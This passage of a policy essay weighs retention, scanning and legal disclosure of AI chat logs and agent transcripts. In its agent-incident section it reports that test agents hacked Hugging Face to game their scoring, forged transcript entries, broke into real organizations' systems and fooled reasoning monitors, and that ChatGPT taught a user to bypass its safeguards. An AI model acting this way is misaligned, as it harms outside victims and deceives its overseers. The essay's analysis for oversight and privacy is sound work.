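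A minimum group size also fails if an attacker can fill the group with fake accounts. Someone who suspected that the teacher was asking about an illness could open dozens of accounts and submit fake chats closely resembling the teacher's. The group would then meet the minimum with only one real member, and its description might include a detail that only the teacher had written. The attacker would need to see the descriptions, so the risk is greatest when a company publishes them or shares them widely.

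Clio has helped Anthropic find some kinds of misuse, including a network of automated accounts that produced spam to manipulate search engines. No single chat appeared to break the rules, but many accounts used prompts with the same structure. Clio also helped Anthropic find harmless chats that its safety classifiers had flagged, such as questions about combat in Dungeons & Dragons.

Anthropic removed the spam accounts, so someone had to trace Clio's description of the group back to particular accounts. This was a sensible use of the tool, but it means that Clio keeps users anonymous only as long as Anthropic restricts who can do this tracing. Investigators need that ability but analysts who study trends don't, so a company could give them separate versions of the tool. A chat in a research study then couldn't easily become evidence against the person who wrote it.

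In 2026 Anthropic ran a pilot in which researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing raw transcripts. Outside researchers may ask questions that a company would rather not ask about its own product, and this arrangement lets them do so without the company handing private conversations to another institution.

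The researchers cannot check a surprising result by opening the chats behind it. If the summarizing model tended to describe users' delusions as "creative writing", they might never find out. A study of this size could also miss rare kinds of misuse. One that occurs in one chat in 100,000 would appear only two or three times, probably too rarely to form a group.

### Adding noise

Clio's safeguards make it harder to learn about one person, but they don't set a mathematical limit on how much someone could learn. Differential privacy does. It requires that a published result would have been almost as likely if any one person's data had been missing. If *D* and *D′* are two sets of chats that differ only in whether they include the teacher's, a method *M* satisfies the basic definition when, for every set of possible results *S*,

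Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller ε makes it stronger. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the teacher's chats are in the data. Published results can raise that estimate to at most about 73 percent with ε = 1, and to at most 52.5 percent with ε = 0.1.

A company usually does this by adding random noise to the count. If 212 accounts asked about toxic household gases, it might publish 209 or 214. When each account can change the count by at most one, the standard method adds an average error of 1/ε, which is one account for ε = 1 and ten accounts for ε = 0.1. An error of ten hardly matters for a count of 212, but it makes a count of six useless.

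The protection also weakens as a company publishes more. In the simplest calculation, the values of ε add up, so twelve monthly reports with ε = 1 have a combined ε of 12. At that level, the guarantee would allow the observer's confidence to rise from 50 percent to more than 99.99 percent. The real reports might reveal far less, but the guarantee would no longer ensure that. A company therefore has to set a limit on the combined ε in advance and stop publishing when it reaches that limit. It also has to decide whether the guarantee covers one chat or everything a person has written, because covering only one chat gives much less protection to someone who uses the model every day.

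In 2025, researchers at Google presented Urania, a system that adds noise to keyword counts, which is much easier than adding it to sentences. Urania groups chats with a differentially private method, then uses the noisy counts to select keywords. A language model writes each group's description from the keywords and never uses the chats directly, so a detail that only one person mentioned is very unlikely to appear. The researchers compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio and found that it could still produce meaningful descriptions, although the method necessarily discards rare details.

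Differential privacy would greatly improve published studies and the kind of outside research in the pilot, and it would protect the teacher against the attacker with dozens of fake accounts. But it can't replace monitoring for misuse, because it makes the result nearly the same whether or not any one person is in the data, and a flag is useful only if it depends on what one person did.

### Whether scanning is a search

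The hardest objection is that software scans every message for wrongdoing without any prior suspicion of the people who wrote them. This is true even if the encryption is perfect and no employee ever opens a chat. If the police had a machine that opened every letter and reported only the criminal ones, few people would accept it just because no officer had read the rest.

OpenAI and Anthropic mainly limit what people can see. OpenAI says its staff don't see the content, and Anthropic says its software looks for serious misuse and leaves human review to the customer. A program that processes an accountant's question about her divorce without keeping it is less intrusive than a colleague who reads the question and remembers it when they next meet. The model also has to process the question to answer it, so having another program scan it at the same time adds fairly little intrusion.

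American law offers some support for this view. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that police did not conduct a Fourth Amendment search when they walked a drug-sniffing dog around a car during a lawful traffic stop, because the sniff could reveal only illegal drugs. The ruling concerns the police, not companies, but its reasoning fits software that matches files against known images of child abuse. It fits chat monitoring much less well, because a flag may expose lawful activity, such as a graduate student's biology research flagged as misuse or an accountant's late-night work from a hotel flagged as a stolen login.

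In Europe the dispute over the word "search" matters less. The GDPR covers any processing of personal data, whether a person or a machine does it, so a company needs a legal basis for the scan even if nobody sees the results. The law also restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company might therefore have to justify separately letting software close accounts without human review.

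The NSA's "affirmative use" test for machines is more practical than counting every automated scan as a search or counting none. Under that test, a scan that finds nothing and leaves no record is not a search, but one that sends OpenAI a severity score or gives an employer a Safety Case is, because somebody can then use the result to act against a particular customer or employee. The FBI's filtering tools caused trouble because agents could single out an American without leaving a record. An AI company would repeat that mistake if it counted the chats its staff opened but not the flags its software raised.

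Sampling is harder to classify. OpenAI's system may store the teacher's chat for 30 days under a sampling policy, even though nothing flagged it as suspicious. Nobody has acted on the chat, but the software can now compare it with whatever the teacher asks next. This kind of storage is closer to the NSA's archive of phone records than to the drug-sniffing dog, although it is smaller and the customer holds it.

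## Agent transcripts and outside investigators

A chat log contains what a person typed and what the model answered. An AI agent works through a task in many steps, and its transcript records each one. According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a transcript contains the initial instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls (commands to other software, such as a request to open a file), and whatever the tools return.

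Tool output causes most of the privacy problems in agent transcripts. When an agent opens a file, the whole file can end up in the transcript. A coding agent may copy in a company's source code and passwords, and an office agent may copy in other people's emails.

### One request, 109 other people

Suppose the accountant in Ohio asks an agent to find out which of a client's customers haven't paid, and to draft reminders. She types one sentence. The agent then does the following:

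1. It searches the client's mailbox and opens 20 emails from nine people, one of whom is paying late because of a divorce.
2. It opens a list of 60 customers with their phone numbers and bank details.
3. It opens the payroll file by mistake, sees the salaries of 40 employees, and closes it.
4. It reads a settings file to get the password for the billing system.
5. It drafts four reminders.

The transcript now contains details about as many as 109 people, plus a working password. None of those people asked the AI model anything or accepted the AI company's terms. A human assistant who opened the payroll file by mistake would soon forget most of it, but the transcript keeps all 40 salaries until somebody deletes it. It may also include guesses by the agent that nobody had written down before, such as that the divorced customer probably can't pay.

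This is incidental collection, and it weakens one of the AI companies' better arguments, that users chose to share their chats with the company. The client's employees made no such choice, and they are in much the same position as an American who emailed a foreign target. A rule that limited only searches for particular users wouldn't protect them either, because an investigator could search for an employee's name and find it in the accountant's transcript.

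### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity exercises broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company linked the activity to its own agents on July 20 and told the public on July 21.

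OpenAI (2026) announced on July 29 that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, would assess how the agents had behaved. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so a single transcript could be longer than several novels combined.

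The investigators matched the messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

The transcripts also gave evidence of the agents' motives, which a list of break-ins and stolen files could not have shown. Many agents had received exercises that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to fool the software that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face more to learn how the scoring worked than to steal the answers.

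These transcripts would have been hard to choose in advance because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that joined the attack started with the same kind of exercise as the others.

### What the records could not settle

Some agents wrongly believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they falsified entries in more than 7 percent of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this technique. They saw no sign of tampering on a larger scale, but they could not have detected a good enough forgery.

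*The agents used better integrity primitives*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that the software carrying out an agent's actions should sign and timestamp each record, using a key the agent can't access. Timestamps would also have helped the investigators, because OpenAI's transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate these times and had only 20 exact ones to check their method against.

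Wijk and colleagues estimated that their transcripts covered a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. They had no messages from an earlier board. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI erased them all on July 6 when it fixed a security problem by switching to a fresh copy of the system that hosted that board. OpenAI had good reason to act fast, but a fix like this can destroy evidence before any scheduled deletion date.

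Three people could not read 1,300 enormous transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model made up about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. The model made mistakes, and its analysis often favored the agents it was reviewing. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent's behavior was malicious and deceptive. *How good are slop-vestigators*, a test of AI models on this kind of investigation, found that the best models covered at most 51 percent of the findings on its scoring list. A company that justifies keeping logs for a long time because they make investigations possible should therefore also show that it can carry out those investigations.

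The investigators also couldn't query the model behind the other 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI had shut it down after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Without the model, nobody could rerun parts of the attack to see what the agents would have done in slightly different circumstances.

### What Anthropic found in old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

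The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts after a month, quite possibly nobody would have known about the incidents.

Anthropic's first search also missed a break-in from January. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside investigator, the company found this fourth incident in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any, and found no other case as serious.

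| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | Still in a 30-day log? | Still in a six-month log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three | April 2026 | July 24 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's fourth | January 2026 | August | No | No |

The "yes" for OpenAI under a 30-day limit assumes the company would have suspended deletion as soon as it recognized its own agents. Otherwise the transcripts from July 7 to 13 would have expired by August 12, and the investigators did not receive most of their transcripts until their last visit, which began on August 15. With a seven-day limit, almost nothing from the attack would have been left by July 20.

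Keeping only flagged transcripts would also have been risky. Anthropic later tested several monitors on its incidents. Most did well, but those that review a model's reasoning after the fact missed the incident that worried the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. The model had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted that reasoning.

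Stored transcripts also let Anthropic correct itself. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models seemed to believe that nothing around them was real. It later restarted the models from points in the old transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 still took harmful actions when Anthropic made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness, which is less flattering to the company than its first explanation, so it is good that the transcripts were still available.

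A transcript that proves an agent broke into a system can also contain the data the agent took. In one incident, Claude extracted login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript but said in July that it could not release others without exposing the organizations involved. A company could remove stolen data from the working copies its investigators use and restrict access to the originals.

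### What outsiders may read and publish

OpenAI set narrow terms for the Hugging Face inquiry. It chose the dates, which excluded the following week, when agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. It agreed to seven questions, none of which covered how well its safeguards had worked or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts it had picked for signs of intrusion. For the third, it used a simple search for agents that had used the message board, which returned 1,196 transcripts.

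OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public, and it allowed the investigators to quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's model. They also admit that in some drafting decisions they considered the risk that companies would stop inviting outsiders in.

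*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* includes a good deal that embarrassed OpenAI, which invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. One commenter on LessWrong's copy therefore went too far in writing that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". But the commenter is right that future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill, and the investigators' own admission shows that this dependence has an effect.

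Later agreements are broader. METR's inquiry into the Anthropic incidents was initially set to run for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic has permitted its employees to share confidential information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

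OpenAI's November agreements with its four outside assessors, including METR, give each organization access within an agreed scope. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic sounds more useful for an investigation, because an outsider who has to agree on a scope first may not know what to ask for. But OpenAI's approach involves four organizations, so a friendly relationship with one of them matters less.

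With this kind of access, one METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and found a number of new weaknesses, according to METR. But each company picked its own examiners, whereas in the bank-data program, SWIFT and the European Commission appoint the overseers who watch the Treasury.

Outside investigators also create another place from which private data can leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. At OpenAI, investigators read transcripts on the company's premises, which avoids sending a second copy elsewhere. If METR's six staff at Anthropic have only the access employees have, they shouldn't be able to browse customers' chats with the strongest models, because by default no employee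 can.

### The EU's six-month minimum

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs from AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply the systems and the organizations that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection laws, provide otherwise.

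These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delays them until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. AI companies therefore can't yet cite the Act as a reason to keep anything for six months.

The rule probably wouldn't have covered the July incidents anyway. The Act exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, and an agent that drafts payment reminders isn't high-risk. The Act also doesn't require a full transcript. A hiring agent's log could show which applications it ranked, when, and with which version of the software, without including every applicant's résumé. Such a log would let an auditor trace a suspicious decision and would contain much less information about applicants, but it would reveal little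 about why an agent had attacked somebody.

### Internal agents and customers' agents

Both companies' incidents involved their own agents during tests. Anthropic says its cybersecurity tests run on separate infrastructure with no access to customers' data. Most of the people and companies in those transcripts are fictional, so keeping the transcripts for a year or more does little harm to privacy unless an agent escapes the test environment. January's incident took about seven months to surface, so there is good reason to keep test transcripts at least that long.

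It is a much weaker argument for keeping the accountant's transcript, with its 109 real people, for seven months. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The models it sells also have safeguards that it switched off for the tests. If a customer's agent breaks into something and the customer stores the transcripts, an outside investigator can read them only if the customer agrees.

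AI companies' staff also use agents for ordinary work. An internal agent that sorts job applications or searches a manager's email collects the same kind of private detail as the accountant's. A long retention limit for every "internal" transcript would cover far more than security tests. A company could base the limit on what an agent could access, keeping transcripts from sealed tests for a long time and transcripts from agents with access to real people's files for a short time.

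## Chat logs in lawsuits and police inquiries

Even if an AI company stores chats only to catch misuse, it can't guarantee that nobody will use them for anything else. Detectives, newspapers with copyright claims and the families of murder victims all have reasons to want them.

### The order to keep deleted chats

In late 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. The Times wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced its work, but OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days after users deleted them. The Times argued that evidence was disappearing, because people who used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

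In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI called the order an "overreach", according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*.

OpenAI told customers that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not Enterprise or Edu. Businesses with zero data retention had no stored chats to preserve. The exemptions therefore mostly protected organizations large enough to negotiate a contract.

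Suppose the accountant in Ohio used her own free account in June 2025 to ask about her divorce, and deleted the chat that evening. OpenAI would normally have erased it by the end of July. Under the order, OpenAI had to keep the chat in a separate store that it said only a small legal and security team could open. She could do little about this, because Wang held that ChatGPT's users were "non-parties" to the lawsuit, as Mashable (2025) reported.

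OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on September 26, 2025, after about four and a half months. But the logs it had already saved remained accessible, and it still had to retain logs from accounts that the Times had flagged. The accountant's chat could therefore remain stored after that duty ended.

### Twenty million strangers' chats

The two sides also fought over chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. The news organizations had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI proposed a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI began removing names and other identifying details from the sample. In October 2025 it offered instead to run the search and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work.

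OpenAI argued that more than 99.99 percent of the chats had nothing to do with the case. The news organizations replied that they needed those chats too. OpenAI's main defense is fair use, which depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers replace the original articles, and a set containing only matches could not show how common the matches were.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November and refused to reconsider in December. She thought users had enough protection because the sample's 20 million chats were a tiny share of the tens of billions OpenAI held, the company was removing identifying details, and a court order limited who could see the rest. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision in January 2026. OpenAI had cited an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein said ChatGPT's users had given their words to the company voluntarily. He also held that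 courts don't have to choose the least intrusive way to produce relevant evidence.

AI companies defend scanning chats with much the same argument about voluntary sharing, and here it worked against one of them. Removing names also has limits with this many chats. If OpenAI's software missed an identifying detail in one chat in a thousand, 20,000 of the chats would still contain one.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times' AI Tool Logs* (2025) reports that Wang refused OpenAI's own request for logs of how the newspaper's staff used an internal AI tool, ruling that they were neither relevant nor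 proportional to the needs of the case.

The news organizations have a legitimate need for evidence, as do the defendants whose cases have led the FBI to run more searches of Section 702 data. In both situations, a court case gives people access to private messages they would otherwise never have seen.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) says 27 other people were wounded.

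OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, the company's vice president of global policy explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because the reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

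The letter does not mention any disagreement inside the company. According to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, roughly a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact Canadian police. Edelson is the victims' law firm, but it was relying on press reports.

The attacker then opened a second account. OpenAI has software to detect banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

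Keeping more chats would not have changed the decision in June 2025, because the software had flagged the account and people had read its contents. Better records might have helped with the second account, but a company may need only a few details, such as a payment card or a device, to recognize a returning user. It can keep those without storing years of conversations.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in a US federal court in April. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reported that thirty more people who were present at the shooting sued in September. They allege that the safety team recommended telling the police and that officials responsible for public relations, including Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, overruled it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied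 that public relations played any part.

British Columbia has also sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). OpenAI wants the US cases moved to Canada, where it says most of the witnesses and evidence are.

An American journalist has published some of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the chatbot had taught the attacker how to get around its own safeguards.

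### A lower threshold for telling the police

At the time of the ban, OpenAI referred a user to the police only if it saw an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary told Canada in the letter that the company had made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to make a referral, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

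OpenAI has not changed its public wording nearly as much. In April, the company still said it notified the police when conversations indicated "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). Outsiders can't tell from that wording that the company now reports people it would previously only have banned.

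OpenAI began working on the criteria with outside experts several months before the letter, but the letter does not mention reviewing old bans. A company that lowers its reporting threshold could review the accounts it had narrowly decided not to report, but only if it still had the chats. This is one of the better reasons to keep flagged chats longer than ordinary ones.

Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the shooting. The company promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its software uses. It also agreed to include Canadian mental health and legal experts in the office that decides whether to inform the police (BetaKit, *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*). CEO Sam Altman apologized to the town in April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called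 the apology "necessary" but "grossly insufficient" (The Next Web (2026)).

In June the federal government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026). The bill would require a chatbot service to interrupt a conversation if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.

Companies would also have to describe any procedures they have for alerting the police and disclose how often they alert them, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026). The firm's summary lists no duty to alert the police. The bill's section on social media would require a company to provide its criteria "if any", so a social media company could apparently comply by saying it has none. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted,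 according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

Publishing the number of reports would still be useful. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation in the first half of 2026 but gives no figure for the violent users OpenAI referred to the police.

### What governments can demand

Police can request user data without waiting for a company to come forward. OpenAI (2026) sets out what it gives American authorities in response to each kind of legal demand. With a subpoena, which often needs no judge's approval, investigators can obtain account details such as a name, email address and payment information. They need a search warrant or its equivalent to get the chats themselves. In an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury, OpenAI may choose to disclose data without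 either.

Suppose a detective suspects the accountant of helping a client hide money. While seeking a warrant, the detective can ask OpenAI to preserve the data in her account for 90 days, and can extend this once for another 90. The warrant must identify her account and the period it covers. OpenAI's policy is to tell her before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional.

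Both companies publish the number of requests they receive. Anthropic's latest figures are for the second half of 2025.

| Government requests | OpenAI, July–Dec 2024 | OpenAI, July–Dec 2025 | OpenAI, Jan–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–Dec 2024 | Anthropic, July–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For account details | 57 | 224 | 620 | 1 | 20 |
| For chats | 13 | 75 | 146 | 0 | 2 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 | 0 | 0 |

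OpenAI's total rose from 71 to 794 in eighteen months. This is still tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and some of the growth must come from having more users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for chats, covering 84 accounts, but only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic complied with both of the requests it received for chats and with seven of the 20 for account details.

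These counts leave out national security demands, which the companies are allowed to report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic between 0 and 99 for 2024, so both numbers could be zero. If an agency obtained chats under FISA, the agency's minimization rules would apply to them, as they do to any other communications it collects under the law.

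Few individual warrants have become public. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data. Homeland Security investigators were looking for the person behind several child abuse websites, who had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared a couple of harmless prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a Star Trek character. The investigators asked OpenAI for information about the user who had written the prompts, although they identified their suspect by other means.

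The Holmes prompt was unusual enough to point to one person. A warrant for everyone who had asked which cleaning products give off toxic gas would cover the chemistry teacher and thousands of others. OpenAI's policy offers some protection because it requires a request to identify the account or accounts "unambiguously". A judge could still decide that the law allows a broader demand.

### The arguments over wider reporting

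Supporters of wider reporting can point to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI employees had read the attacker's chats, and the company now says it should have reported them. Nobody can know whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting, but it would have given officers a chance to investigate. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, wants laws that require companies to report threats, because "the only people looking at safety systems" also profit from the product.

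A precedent from medicine is the California Supreme Court's 1976 ruling that a therapist who believes a patient will seriously harm somebody must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask more questions, while a reviewer at an AI company may have only a few pages of text that could be a plan, fiction or a joke.

As with flags for misuse, false reports could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 20 of them are planning an attack. If the company reports one innocent user in 100,000, it will send the police to about 1,000 innocent people to reach those 20. OpenAI told a Canadian newspaper that reporting users too often could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. The company was defending its own decision, but the risk is real, especially for someone in a mental health crisis.

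Users might also stop talking about violent thoughts if they expected to be reported, including some whom a chatbot could have guided toward help. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, worries that overly strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to the people who need them. He also points out that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear. There does not seem to be good evidence on how many people would stay silent, or on how often a chatbot talks somebody out of violence.

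An article on Bill C-34 in The Epoch Times argues against turning AI companies into go-betweens for users and the police. A company that faces fines for missing a threat, but no penalty for a false alarm, has a reason to report too much. To limit this problem for child abuse material, US law requires companies to report what they find but does not require them to search for it. If the government ordered the search, a court might treat the company as a government agent and apply the Fourth Amendment.

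A duty to report only what a company finds gives it an incentive not to look. The lawsuits against OpenAI create a similar incentive, since the families' case depends largely on what the company's reviewers knew. A company that had never scanned the chats would have been less able to prevent the attack, but also harder to accuse of ignoring a warning. Lawmakers who want more reports may therefore have to require some monitoring as well, which would make the constitutional problem worse in the United States.

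### Uses a company is forced to allow and uses it chooses

A company's privacy promises don't override a warrant or a court order. OpenAI had told ChatGPT users it would erase the chats they deleted, but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep them. The best protection is for the company not to have the chat at all. Customer-held encryption keys help less, because a detective can take the warrant to the customer instead. Anthropic already encourages agencies to go to the customer. If the customer is an accounting firm, the firm would then have the chance to object, but an accountant whose chats were sought would depend on the firm to object for her.

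Training and advertising are different because the company chooses them, without a court order. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI updated its privacy policy in June 2026 to disclose that it receives information about Free and Go users from advertisers and other data partners, and uses it to personalize ads. That information comes from outside the chats, so the disclosure doesn't mean that OpenAI is using its safety logs for advertising. A contract or a regulator could stop it from using the logs that way.

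Regulators have had some success in limiting what companies use personal data for. After Canada's privacy commissioner investigated how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT, the company agreed to measures that will "significantly limit" the personal information it uses to train new models (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*). Canadian authorities were therefore asking OpenAI to tell the police more about its users and to use less of their data itself. These demands are compatible because a company can report a dangerous user without training on that person's chats.

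US law lets a company tell the police about an emergency, such as a violent threat, but generally doesn't require it to, so OpenAI could change its threshold for reporting threats without outside approval. A mandatory reporting law would remove that discretion.

How a company chooses to use chat logs also affects what others can force it to disclose, because it may keep logs longer for some uses. Anthropic can keep a consumer's chats for up to five years if the person allows training, and a detective with a warrant can obtain them for as long as they exist. If the accountant allows training, her questions about her divorce could still exist four years later, and her husband's lawyer could ask a court to make her produce them.

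## Which rules suit AI usage logs

Intelligence agencies have tried nearly every rule that an AI company might apply to its usage logs. For some rules, there are figures from before and after they took effect, but for others the evidence is mainly a record of how they failed.

| Rule | Where tried | Measured result | How it failed | What an AI company would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention limit | NSA, US Treasury, MI5, Dutch services, Anthropic | Dutch services destroyed most of five datasets, but only after an order | Exceptions, forgotten copies, broken deletion software | A list of every copy, and dummy chats to test deletion |
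| Written reasons | FBI | Searches failing the query standard fell from 9.4% to under 1%, alongside other reforms | Stock phrases; agents who read results without giving a reason | A box that staff must fill in before a chat opens |
| Approval before search | NSA phone records, FBI | Two bad searches in batches since lawyers began approving every batch | One approval reached three hops; some requests waited months | A second person, and software that runs only the approved search |
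| Search off by default | FBI | US-person search terms fell 86% from 2020 to 2022 | A filter let agents single people out with no record | General staff searches that leave out chats |
| Live blocking | US Treasury | Overseers stopped 22 of 29,807 searches live and blocked 92 later | Most blocks came after analysts could have read the results | Overseers whom an outside body appoints, on every shift |
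| Full audit | FBI | 98.6% of about 9,089 searches followed the rules | Auditors checked only searches that agents had labeled | A record of every access to the chats, whatever the tool |
| Data held by another party | Phone companies; customers of OpenAI and Anthropic | Phone program produced 15 reports for $100 million | Errors nobody could trace; customers who may be suspects | Links that staff can trace and undo, and a way to suspend a customer |
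| Limits on sharing | NSA, US Treasury, OpenAI | NSA revealed 24,487 US-person identities in 2025 | Court orders override a company's promises | One team that handles and counts every disclosure |

The FBI changes with the best evidence are leaving Section 702 data out of a search unless the agent asks for it and requiring a lawyer to approve large batches of searches. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General reports that the FBI's internal auditors checked samples of searches from before and after these changes, and the share that met the query standard rose from 82 percent to 96 percent. The second sample was much smaller, and agents had also received new training, so the two changes cannot be credited with the whole increase.

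*Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, gives a newer compliance rate of 98.9 percent. That rate still covers only searches that agents labeled as US-person queries.

An AI company should probably start with the same two changes. If chats turn up in every general staff search, approvers and auditors will spend their time reviewing chat searches that nobody meant to run.

Too much checking can also discourage people from investigating. Some FBI agents reportedly avoided searches, and a reviewer at an AI company might similarly close a worrying flag to avoid the paperwork. Almost every witness the Inspector General interviewed wanted FBI staff to have a way to practice searches without using real data, but the bureau's main system is too old to support it. An AI company could build a practice system from invented chats.

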